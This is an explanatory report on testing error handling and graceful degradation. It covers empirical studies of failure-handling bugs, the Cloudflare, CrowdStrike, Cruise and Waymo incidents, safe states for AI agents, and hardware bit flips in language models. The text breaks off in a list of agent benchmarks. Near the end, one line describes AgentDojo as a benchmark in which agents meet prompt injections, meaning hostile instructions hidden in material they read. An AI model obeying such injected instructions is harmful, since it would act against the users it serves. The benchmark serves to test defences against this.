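The time that work takes is less clear. *Time Spent on Hardening* (2025) describes a developer of fault-tolerance software who looked for research on how much time programmers spend detecting and handling problems. The only figure the developer found, in a 1995 book, was that code for this purpose often makes up more than two-thirds of a production system.

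## Error-handling code and why it goes untested

Error-handling code may make up much of a production system, but it rarely runs. Suppose a program's disk calls fail once in a million times, and its test suite makes 10,000 of them. The code that handles a disk failure will run in about one of every hundred passes through the suite. If a live service runs the same program and makes a billion disk calls a day, that code will run about 1,000 times daily.

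When a handler does run, the program is already in an unusual state, which the programmer had to imagine in advance. *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?* (Stoica, Sethi and colleagues, 2024) describes an example in HDFS, a file system that spreads data over many computers. If a connection failed while HDFS was preparing to read a block of data, the handler tried to log the program's state. When the connection failed early, some of the objects needed for logging didn't exist yet, so the handler itself crashed. A test in which the connection failed later could have run the same handler and passed.

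### Catastrophic failures in distributed systems

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examines how faults turned into outages in five widely used systems that store or process data across many computers: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. All five were supposed to survive the loss of individual components.

The researchers searched each project's public bug database for failures from 2010 or later with one of the three highest priority ratings. They excluded reports in which the same person had reported and fixed the problem, since these probably came from testing. They drew about 40 failures at random from each system, 198 in all, and reproduced 73 by hand. They classed 48 of the 198 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system.

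In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected and signaled a non-fatal error, for example by throwing an exception, but then handled it wrongly. Only 25% of the other failures involved bad error handling. The table breaks down the catastrophic failures.

| What went wrong | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| Handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| Handler caught too many kinds of error and shut the system down | 8% |
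| Handler contained a note such as "TODO" | 2% |
| Other mistake that any test of the faulty lines would have exposed | 23% |
| Complex mistake in error handling | 34% |
| Something other than error handling | 8% |

The first three rows, 35% of the total, are mistakes that a reviewer could spot without knowing how the system works. In HDFS, a handler meant to shut down computers running the wrong software version also caught every other exception, so a glitch in the central server shut down every storage computer in the cluster. In MapReduce, a handler that contained only a log message and a "TODO" comment took down a cluster of 4,000 computers.

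Complex mistakes in error-handling code are much harder to anticipate than simple ones. One computer with faulty memory read many blocks from HDFS and reported nearly all of them as corrupt. HDFS accepted the reports without checking the stored copies and marked the blocks as permanently lost for everyone.

The study could not count the errors that handlers dealt with correctly, so the 92% figure doesn't mean that error handlers usually fail. The figure is also based on only 48 failures, 21 of them from HBase, and with sampling error alone the true share could be anywhere from about 80% to 97%. Yuan and colleagues cite an earlier study of IBM's MVS operating system in which bad error recovery caused 21% of all failures and 36% of those with high impact. Both shares are much smaller than 92%, but there too error handling mattered more in the worst failures.

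To see how common the trivial mistakes were, the researchers wrote Aspirator, a tool that scans compiled Java code for them without running it. Aspirator would have caught the causes of 33% of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems, but this test favors the tool because the researchers had derived its rules from the same failures. Better evidence comes from the latest versions of nine systems, where it found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices, along with 115 false alarms. The researchers reported 171 of these problems to the developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17.

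Comments in the code suggest why developers left the handlers unfinished. One empty handler in HBase carried the comment "Will never happen", but the exception could occur if a number grew too large. A programmer on another project, CloudStack, wrote "Why this can happen? Ask God not me." Deadlines also play a part. Yuan and colleagues ran Aspirator on its own code and found five empty handlers that they had added only to make the program compile.

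### File systems that drop error codes

Error-handling code can't run if the error never reaches it. In Linux, a function typically reports a problem by returning an error code, which its caller has to save and check. *EIO* (Gunawi, Rubio-González and colleagues, 2008) traced 34 common error codes through all the Linux file systems and three major types of storage driver. In 1,153 (13%) of the 9,022 calls that could return one of these codes, the caller discarded it.

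File systems discarded 19.6% of error codes from operations that write data or wait for a write to finish, but only 4.3% of those from reads. The discarded read errors all came from operations that fetch data before it is needed and can fetch it again later.

To confirm that a discarded error code could cause a silent failure, the researchers made selected disk operations fail. In one experiment, a client computer sent new data to a file server and asked it to save the data to disk. The write failed, but the client received no error. Even a program that checked every error code would have assumed its data was safe.

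Not every discarded error code is a bug. Of the 54 calls to one function, 53 ignored its error code, which suggests that ignoring it may be safe. On the other hand, Gunawi and colleagues counted an error code as handled if the caller checked it, even if the caller then did the wrong thing.

About three quarters of the discarded error codes came from functions whose callers ignored the result more often than not, so many of these omissions were probably deliberate. Gunawi's *Towards Reliable Storage Systems* quotes a comment from ext3, a widely used Linux file system: "There's no way of reporting error ... to userspace. So ignore it." A fault-injection test can reveal such an omission, but fixing it may require building a new recovery mechanism rather than adding a missing line of code.

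### Defects in retry code

Many errors are temporary, so programs often respond by trying again. Stoica and colleagues examined 70 retry bugs in widely used open-source Java systems and found that they fell almost evenly into three groups:

- Whether to retry (25 bugs): Elasticsearch treated a user's cancellation of a job as a temporary error and kept trying to save the job's results.
- When to retry, and how many times (23 bugs): HDFS stopped only when the number of attempts equaled the configured maximum, so a negative maximum made it retry forever.
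- How to retry (22 bugs): when HBase failed partway through creating a set of files, it left the finished ones in place, and they caused every later attempt to fail.

An AI agent has to make the same decisions when a tool call fails.

These systems had thousands of unit tests, which check small pieces of code. Close to 10% of the tests ran code that could retry, but temporary errors almost never occurred during testing. Only 0.1% to 0.5% of the tests caused an error on purpose, and most of those just checked that the right handler caught it. Some tests also set the maximum number of retries to two or fewer, so they could not reveal a program that would retry forever.

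Stoica and colleagues built Wasabi, a tool that finds retry code with the help of GPT-4 and then reruns existing tests with injected exceptions. It injects each exception once in one run to check whether the program continues correctly after a retry, and up to 100 times in another to check whether it waits between attempts and eventually stops.

Wasabi's fault injection produced 63 bug reports, of which the researchers judged 42 to be correct. When they ran the original tests many times without injection, none of the faulty retry code ran. Wasabi also looks for bugs by analyzing the source code, which brought the total to 109 real bugs in 191 reports. Even with injection, the existing tests reached only 135 of the 323 pieces of retry code Wasabi identified, so injection alone left most of the retry code untested.

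### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. On 18 November 2025, many of those visitors began seeing error pages, and Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

Cloudflare gives each request a score that indicates whether it came from a bot. The scoring model relies on a file listing the traits, or features, it should consider, which Cloudflare rebuilds every five minutes and sends to all its machines. One morning, a change to database permissions caused the query that builds the file to return duplicate rows. The proxy, which is the software that routes traffic, had room for 200 features. About 60 were in use, but the duplicates pushed the new file over the limit.

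The proxy's code checked the limit and produced an error. It then called `unwrap`, a Rust function that returns the result if an operation succeeded and stops the program if it failed. This matches the pattern that Yuan and colleagues found, since the software had signaled the error and could have kept running with the previous file.

Some customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which failed without showing error pages. It gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away many real visitors.

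For a while, the database alternated between producing good and bad files, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down by coincidence. They stopped distributing the bad file at 14:24 UTC, about three hours after the trouble began, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. A backlog of login attempts, which retries made worse, then slowed Cloudflare's customer dashboard for most of another hour.

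A tester could have exposed the problem by loading a file with 201 features into a test copy of each proxy. To pass, a proxy would have had to keep working with the last valid file and raise an alarm. The new proxy would have crashed. The old one would have shown no error pages, so the test also needed to compare the bot scores with the correct ones.

Cloudflare said it would start checking its own configuration files as strictly as data from users. Before it had finished its improvements, a second outage on 5 December affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). InfoQ (2026) reports that both outages followed configuration changes that spread across the network almost instantly. Cloudflare planned to introduce such changes in stages and roll them back automatically if something went wrong. It announced in May 2026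 that it had completed this work.

### CrowdStrike's missing input

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is security software that runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash can bring down the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, an update containing new detection rules crashed Windows computers running the sensor. CrowdStrike sends out these rules as data files between software releases.

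According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the rules for one kind of activity had 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed because the test rules, and the first ones sent to customers, all had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never read the missing value. CrowdStrike then released new rules, one of which required a specific match in that field. The sensor read past the end of its list of values, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had checked the new rules with a validation program, but that program was also written as if the sensor would supply 21 values.

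Unlike Cloudflare's proxy, CrowdStrike's sensor did not signal an error that a handler could deal with. According to the Windows crash report, an ordinary exception handler can't catch this type of memory fault. The sensor needed to check the length of the list before reading from it, and CrowdStrike added that check six days later.

The simplest test would have used a rule with a specific value in the 21st field. A more general test would have supplied one value fewer than the rule required and checked that the sensor rejected the rule and kept running. CrowdStrike's automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, all with a wildcard in that field. The company also tests new sensor releases internally with fault injection and fuzzing, and finishes with Microsoft's certification tests, but those use the rule files that exist at the time. Injecting other faults could not reveal this one unless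 a rule made the sensor read the missing value.

CrowdStrike now tests every field without a wildcard and tests each new rule before release. It also sends new rules to small groups of computers first, which it did not do with the July update.

### Chaos engineering

Even a good laboratory test may leave out some of the conditions in a live service. In chaos engineering, engineers inject faults into the live service. Netflix popularized the practice with Chaos Monkey, a tool that shuts down some of the company's servers at random.

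A careful experiment begins with a steady-state hypothesis, a prediction that some measure of normal service will stay within its usual range despite the fault. For example, an online shop might predict that at least 99% of checkouts will still succeed if its product recommendation service stops responding. The engineers limit the scope by injecting the fault for only 1% of customers, and compare them with another 1% who are unaffected. They also set an abort rule, such as ending the experiment automatically if checkout success falls below 97%.

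Like chaos experiments, the staged rollouts that Cloudflare and CrowdStrike adopted limit the scope of a problem and stop when something goes wrong. But a staged rollout catches only the faults that a new release happens to contain, while a chaos experiment introduces one deliberately. An abort rule works only if the engineers can undo the damage, so it would be a poor safeguard against a fault like CrowdStrike's, because a computer that has crashed may not be able to receive a corrected file.

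The evidence that chaos engineering reduces outages is largely testimony from companies that use it or sell tools for it. Their accounts can show that an experiment found a particular weakness, but they are poor evidence that outages became less frequent. A company that adopts the practice often improves its monitoring and backup systems at the same time. Major outages are also rare enough that their number can fall by chance. If a company averages four a year and nothing changes, it still has about a 24% chance of having two or fewer next year, assuming outages occur independently.

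The evidence that fault injection finds bugs is stronger. Wasabi, for example, found 42 by rerunning existing tests. But that work took place outside live services, and nobody measured how many outages it prevented. Injection also misses many bugs. Hadoop's developers already had their own error-injection tools, but the Hadoop failures that Yuan and colleagues studied still occurred.

The same study gives reasons both for and against experimenting on a live service. One reason for it is that 38% of the failures occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time, which is hard to recreate in a short test. An unreachable computer, which is easy to simulate, helped trigger 24% of the failures. But most failures needed several events, usually in a particular order, so shutting down computers at random could easily miss them. Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from the error handler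 and working out which events would make it run. Three computers were enough to trigger 98% of the failures, and a unit test could reproduce 77%, so developers could have looked for most of these bugs without putting customers at risk.

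## Degraded modes, safe states and criteria for graceful degradation

An online shop degrades gracefully if it still takes orders after its recommendation service stops, and its engineers had already decided that customers could do without recommendations for a while. Testers can check that a system degrades gracefully only if somebody has written down beforehand which losses are acceptable, how large they may be, and how quickly the system must settle into its reduced service.

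### Weaker specifications

*Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) treats a specification as a set of constraints that designers can relax one at a time. A program must meet its preferred specification while it can satisfy all the constraints. If a change in its environment makes that impossible, it must meet a weaker specification, which permits some behavior the designers would rather avoid.

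Suppose the shop keeps its queue of orders on two computers in different cities. It wants to ship orders in the sequence they arrived, and to ship each order only once. If the link between the cities breaks, the two computers can no longer coordinate, and the shop may have to relax one or both constraints:

| Constraints still in force | What customers may experience |
|---|---|
| In sequence, and only once | Normal service |
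| Only once | A later order ships before an earlier one |
| In sequence | Some orders ship twice |
| Neither | Both problems |

The four specifications don't form a simple ranking, because shipping out of sequence and shipping twice are different problems and neither is a weaker version of the other. Mathematicians call this kind of partial ordering a lattice, and Herlihy and Wing call their method a relaxation lattice. The shop has to choose which of the two problems it prefers. A tester can then cut the link and compare the shipments with the specification for the constraints still in force. If an order never ships, the shop fails the test, because none of the four specifications allows that.

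Each added constraint doubles the number of possible combinations, so a system with ten constraints has 1,024 possible specifications. The number of combinations of failed components grows in the same way. *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation* makes this manageable by grouping components into subsystems, then assesses how useful the whole system remains when several components have failed.

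Designers also need to specify what happens when more faults occur than they planned for. In *Graceful degradation via versions*, Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007) point out that a fault-tolerant system is correct only under its failure model, which typically limits how many failures can occur at once. If more occur, the system may become completely unavailable. The paper proposes three specifications for useful behavior beyond that limit.

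### Average performance and the worst step

A system that loses function in steps is neither working nor failed, so a reliability figure alone doesn't describe it well. Meyer (1980), in *On Evaluating the Performability of Degradable Computing Systems*, introduced "performability" to evaluate performance and reliability together. The simplest version is an average:

expected performance = Σ pᵢ × rᵢ

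Here pᵢ is the share of time the system spends in state i, and rᵢ is how well it performs in that state.

As an example, the table shows the air flow, as a percentage of normal, in two made-up ventilation systems for a road tunnel. System B has a spare fan, so its first failure does not reduce the flow, but its controller shuts the whole system down after the third.

| Failed fans | System A | System B |
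|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 80 |
| 3 | 40 | 0 |

The two systems give the same result in a test with every fan working. Both also average 60% of normal air flow over the three faulty states, if each lasts equally long. But a single further fault can reduce air flow by up to 80 percentage points in system B, compared with at most 20 in system A. If the tunnel needs 30% of normal air flow to keep smoke out of the escape routes, only system A provides it in every state.

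In practice, a tunnel would spend much more time with one failed fan than with three. If one, two and three failed fans account for 90%, 9% and 1% of faulty time, the averages become 77.8% for system A and 97.2% for system B. System B now looks far better, although it still fails completely at the third fault.

The full measure of performability avoids this problem because it generally requires the whole probability distribution of performance, as Meyer explains in *Closed-Form Solutions of Performability*. The distribution shows that system B falls below 30% for 1% of its faulty time and system A never does. It can also favor system B if the tunnel has to close whenever air flow drops below 75%, because system B keeps it open for 99% of the faulty time, compared with 90% for system A. The operator has to decide how much extra traffic is worth the risk of losing all ventilation.

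### Five criteria that a test can check

The tunnel's operator could write the following requirements and test them by disabling fans in different combinations:

| Criterion | Example requirement |
|---|---|
| Weaker specification | At least 60% of normal air flow with two fans out |
| Expected performance | At least 75% on average while any fan is out |
| Bounded loss per fault | No single further fault costs more than 25 percentage points |
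| Time to a safe state | Entrances closed within 60 seconds of air flow falling below 30% |
| Correct announcement | Control room shows the true number of working fans within 10 seconds |

System A meets the first three requirements, while system B fails on bounded loss.

The time limit should depend on how fast the danger develops. In the solvent tank, the frozen-reading check turns the heater off within 11 minutes, and the solvent needs about 20 minutes to warm from 60 °C to 80 °C, which leaves a margin of about nine minutes. A check that took 25 minutes would put the tank in the same safe state, but only after the vapor had become flammable.

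To test the announcement, the tester has to inject faults into the reporting as well as the fans, because a faulty indicator could lead operators to keep letting traffic in or to close the tunnel unnecessarily.

### The minimal risk condition

Closing a tunnel's entrances protects drivers who haven't reached it but does little for those already inside. Similarly, stopping a car may be safe on a wide shoulder, risky in a traffic lane and disastrous on a level crossing.

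SAE J3016, the document that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At level 4, the automated driving system has to reach this condition without human help, while at level 3 a human driver is the fallback. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the risk doesn't have to be as low as possible, and that J3016 disclaims any safety scope.

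The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith proposed splitting the term into an attainable condition and an expected condition (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2022). The attainable condition is the best state the driving system can reach with its current abilities. The expected condition is what a properly working driving system should reach, given the state of the road and the rest of the vehicle.

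If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected. If a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors but the wheels and engine still work and the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane may again be the best the car can do. In that case the driving system has failed, because the car is expected to reach the shoulder.

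Without this distinction, a system that can only stop in its lane always achieves its minimal risk condition, because the definition depends on what the system can do, and a tester could never record a failure. Smith concedes that the boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either.

### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her at about 19 mph and stopped with her underneath it. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over, dragging her roughly 20 feet.

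According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's software directed it either to pull over or to stay put after a collision, depending on factors such as the location and severity of the impact. In the collision that led to the recall, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this defect once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It recalled the software on 950 vehicles and reported that the updated version would have kept the car where it was.

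Pulling over is a sensible response to many side impacts, so a test that started with a correctly classified collision would have missed the problem. A tester could instead inject the classification error in a simulation by placing a pedestrian under the car and telling the software that the impact was from the side. The car would pass if it stayed still because of other evidence, such as the camera images.

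Injecting component failures would probably not have exposed this behavior. Koopman's account draws on investigations that Cruise commissioned, and the technical investigators found no hardware or software failure that caused the crash. The car's sensors picked up signs of the pedestrian, including her legs in a side camera's view, but the software did not recognize that she was trapped.

The car eventually stopped because one of its wheels was slipping against the pedestrian's legs, which triggered a degraded mode. Koopman reports that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The software still hadn't detected a person, only that the car wasn't moving as it should. A check like this can limit the harm from situations the designers didn't foresee, because it doesn't need to identify the cause.

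Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have avoided this because stranded robotaxis had blocked traffic in earlier incidents and drawn heavy criticism.

### Waymo, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

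Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. For the first few hours, they handled the dark signals without notable trouble. Requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, though some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on autonomously, and after the others people had to retrieve it.

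SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that at least three stopped Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. SFCTA also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to be the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

Waiting for confirmation is a cautious choice for one car at one broken traffic light, but during a blackout hundreds of cars may need help at the same time. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it had per car, but made-up numbers can show how the delay builds. Suppose the operators can answer 40 requests a minute. If 30 arrive each minute, cars rarely wait long. If 50 arrive each minute, the queue grows by ten every minute, and a car that joins it after an hour will wait 15 minutes.

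To reveal this, a tester would have to simulate the whole fleet, turn off a third of the city's signals, and record how long the cars wait and what they block. Repeated tests of a single car at a dark signal would not be enough. Waymo said its confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests for help and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests.

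The fixes still depend partly on communication with the cars. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars would have had no remote assistance if the power cut had also taken down all wireless networks. Koopman argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. His advice to wait for remote help after a collision would also be harder to follow in an earthquake, unless the operator answered those calls first. Waymo told the supervisors that it had created a system for prioritizing operational problems.

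The city was also slow to learn what mode the fleet was in. Text messages quoted in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) show that at about 8:24 pm, nearly two and a half hours after Waymo suspended service, the mayor was still asking the company's chief executive whether the cars were completely off the roads. The chief executive replied that all of them had pulled over or were returning to base.

### What the rules require

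New international rules could allow similar gaps. The United Nations forum that writes vehicle regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems in June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the resulting regulations is still a draft, which the United Nations (2026) circulated in July with six months for objections.

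The rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate than "minimal risk condition". Manufacturers must report when a vehicle fails to reach this condition. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal to revise the reporting section, observed that the text did not require a report under this heading if the vehicle stopped in an unsafe place or if conflicts occurred while it was stopping. A car that blocked a fire engine could therefore count as having reached this condition.

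General rules for AI are less specific. Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It lets developers choose how to achieve robustness, and gives "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans" as one option. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

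The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Under measure 2.6, organizations should demonstrate that a system can "fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". This comes closer to a test requirement because it specifies a condition under which the system should fail safely.

Neither the Act nor the framework defines the safe state. A single definition could hardly cover both a medical scanner and a program that screens job applications. But if developers choose their own definition, they can choose one that their system always meets. Smith warned of this with cars that can only stop in their lane.

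### The safe state of an AI agent

An AI agent, meaning a language model that acts in steps by calling tools, has no road shoulder to pull onto. Its developer can choose from roughly four responses when something goes wrong:

- Stop: the agent takes no further action. This is safe only if the situation it leaves behind is safe.
- Refuse: the agent declines the task. This works best before it has changed anything, and how often models do so when they should is a separate measurement.
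- Hand over: the agent passes the task to a person. It helps only if that person is available in time and learns exactly what the agent has already done.
- Undo: the agent reverses its earlier steps. It can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't make somebody forget an email.

The right choice can change several times during one task. Suppose a clinic asks an agent to move a patient's scan to an earlier date. The agent finds a free slot, cancels the old appointment, books the new one and tells the patient. The table shows what happens if the booking system or the messaging tool fails between these steps.

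| Last completed step | Situation if the agent stops | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Found a free slot | Old appointment still stands | Stop and report the problem |
| Canceled the old appointment | Patient has no appointment | Restore the old one, or get a person to help urgently |
| Booked the new appointment | Patient doesn't know about it | Have a person phone the patient |

Stopping is harmless after the first step but could delay a diagnosis after the second. Undoing the second step may not work either, because another patient may have taken the old slot. An agent that refused to continue and accurately explained why would still leave the patient without a scan if nobody read its message.

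The clinic could avoid the most dangerous situation by having the agent book the new appointment before it cancels the old one. If the booking fails, the old appointment still stands. If the cancellation fails, the patient has two appointments and the clinic may waste a slot, which is a smaller loss. The patient could still miss the earlier scan if nobody tells them about it.

A tester can check this by interrupting the agent after every step and inspecting both the clinic's records and the agent's final message. The pass criteria could be that the patient always has at least one valid appointment, that no interruption creates more than one extra booking, and that a person receives an accurate account within ten minutes. The tester should also interrupt many agents at once, because if the booking system goes down while 200 of them are working, the same few receptionists may receive 200 requests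 for help.

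## Hardware faults in neural networks

Engineers can list the ways that chips running a neural network might fail. The network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in memory as bits, and radiation or a worn circuit can flip a bit, as in any other program. A tester can therefore write a fault model without knowing what any weight does. A network with 27 billion weights of 16 bits each has 432 billion bits that could flip, so the tester would inject faults into a random sample of them.

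Other standard methods also apply to neural networks. *High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2020) applies stuck-at faults to the multipliers of an AI chip. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes experiments that expose working chips to a neutron beam to measure realistic error rates. A fault may have no effect on the output, crash the program, or cause silent data corruption, meaning a wrong output with no warning.

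### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format called float16, which works like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, five give an exponent e, and ten give the mantissa m, which holds the digits:

value = ± (1 + m/1024) × 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵

A weight of 0.1875 is 1.5 × 2⁻³, so m is 512 and e is 12, or 01100 in binary. The table shows the result of flipping different bits.

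| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.1876 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.125 |
| Sign bit | −0.1875 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.375 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 0.0007 |
| Highest exponent bit | 12,288 |

Most of these changes have little effect because a layer of the network adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs. But a weight of 12,288 dominates the sum. Nearly all weights are between −2 and 2, where the highest exponent bit is 0, so flipping that bit typically multiplies the weight by 65,536.

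In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped bits in the intermediate results of three language models. Without faults, one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini, answered 84% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Flips in the highest exponent bit cut this to about 63%, while flips in any other bit left it above 80%. Faults in the last few layers did slightly more damage than faults in earlier layers, because fewer layers remained to absorb the error.

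The effect of a flip also depends on the number format. Bfloat16, a format common in training, has eight exponent bits, so the same flip would turn 0.1875 into about 6.4 × 10³⁷. Huang and colleagues found that bfloat16 was the most vulnerable format, followed by float32, float16 and integers. Float32 also has eight exponent bits, but a random flip is half as likely to hit the highest one because the format has 32 bits instead of 16.

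Integers have no exponent, so a single bit flip changes an eight-bit integer by at most half its range. Even so, *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports rare collapses in a small eight-bit language model. The researchers ran 500 trials, each flipping about three in every 10,000 weight bits. Most trials barely affected the model, but in 26 its predictions became useless. In some of those 26, a single flip was enough to reproduce the collapse.

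Flipping bits in a model's weights tests only part of the chip. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the registers of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models. On average, a single flip crashed the program or changed the output of a small language model in 21.7% of runs. Flips in the low-order bits silently changed the output in less than 1% of runs but caused a crash in about 17%. Registers also hold memory addresses, and even a small change to an address can direct the program to the wrong location in memory.

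### From image classifiers to language models

*Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) tested 19 image classifiers. In nearly all of them, 40–50% of the weights had at least one bit that, if flipped alone, could reduce the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. In the networks where the paper compared the two directions, only flips from 0 to 1 did this much damage.

A random bit flip was much less likely to be harmful. In one large classifier, VGG16, 42% of the weights were vulnerable, but Hong and colleagues conservatively assumed that only one of the 32 bits in each was dangerous. A random flip therefore had about a 1.3% chance of doing serious damage. Both figures are correct, so whether the network looks fragile or robust depends on which one is reported.

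The belief that neural networks tolerate random bit flips came mainly from studying classifiers, as Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*. A classifier chooses one label from a fixed list, so a small error often leaves its choice unchanged. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token influences the next. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy scores could make these models look resilient even when the quality of their text had fallen significantly. Performance fell more on tasks that needed more complex reasoning.

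Huang and colleagues also compared Phi-3.5-mini with a larger model in the same family that uses only some of its weights for each token. A bit flip in an unused weight has no effect, and a random weight fault lowered the larger model's accuracy on a set of science questions by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the smaller one. But the larger model has 11 times as many weights, so if every bit is equally likely to flip, it would have 11 times as many faults and lose about five times as much accuracy overall. Like the do-nothing instructions that raise a program's coverage, the extra weights make each fault less harmful on average without making the system safer.

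### Silent data corruption in large fleets

Estimates of how often chips corrupt data on their own come from companies with large fleets. Meta (2025) attributes many silent errors to defects in the silicon. ZenML reports Meta's estimate that silent corruption affects about one in a thousand modern accelerators, compared with one device in a million for bit flips caused by radiation in the past. Neither figure includes a time period, so neither can be converted into a failure rate.

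Reports from training runs give a better idea of how often silent corruption occurs. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Meta cluster of 16,000 GPUs where hardware failed every 2.78 hours and silent corruption accounted for about 1.4% of the failures, or about one case every eight days. Google reported one every week or two in its own clusters.

The most detailed evidence comes from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegis, a tool that checks calculations during training. When a GPU multiplies two tables of numbers, Aegis can calculate the row totals of the result by a second method that takes less computation, then compare the two sets of totals. Rounding also causes small differences, so a mismatch is only a possible sign of a fault. Aegis then repeats the suspect calculation while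 the GPU is idle and compares the results bit by bit. It also compares results that the training process already calculates twice.

During 35 million GPU-hours, Aegis found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three caused a visible training failure. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days in a job that uses 10,000 GPUs. The true rate is at least this high, because Aegis checked only some of the calculations.

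However, an average rate is a poor guide to any single GPU, because most had no detected incidents and a few had several. As engineers removed the faulty GPUs, the number of detected incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second.

All the incidents were reproducible on the GPUs where they first occurred, which points to lasting defects rather than one-off errors caused by radiation. But the defects were intermittent. Lei and colleagues repeated the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went visibly wrong. The vendor's diagnostic tests, which take hours, found the fault in two of eight machines. All eight had passed stress tests before entering service, so the sample is biased toward faults that such tests miss.

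Zheng and colleagues, also at ByteDance, examined 23 defective GPUs. About 40% of the defects appeared around a year after the GPU entered service, which suggests wear. Some GPUs gave wrong results only for particular operations or ranges of input values, and one was off by less than 0.001. Memory error counts, temperatures and clock speeds looked normal.

A single random bit flip is therefore a crude imitation of these defects, which can recur whenever certain numbers pass through a certain circuit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports the distribution of wrong-bit patterns that resulted from injecting faults into individual logic gates of a simulated data-center GPU over three million simulator-hours. Testers could make their experiments more realistic by injecting those patterns instead of single flips.

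### Agents with a damaged weight

An agent can sometimes notice that a step went wrong and try again, so a wrong output from the model does not always make the task fail. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), Rubey, Coalson and colleagues tested whether agents recover this way when the fault is in the model itself. For each faulted run, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and left them flipped until the run ended. They chose two bits because the error-correcting memory in modern GPUs is designed to correct a single flip. The tools and the simulated environment had no faults.

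The study covered 218 tasks and 6,814 runs, more than 4,300 of them with a fault. The tasks came from three benchmarks:

- HomeBench, in which the model turns requests into commands for smart-home devices.
- AgentDojo, in which an agent uses tools and may encounter a prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in the material it reads.
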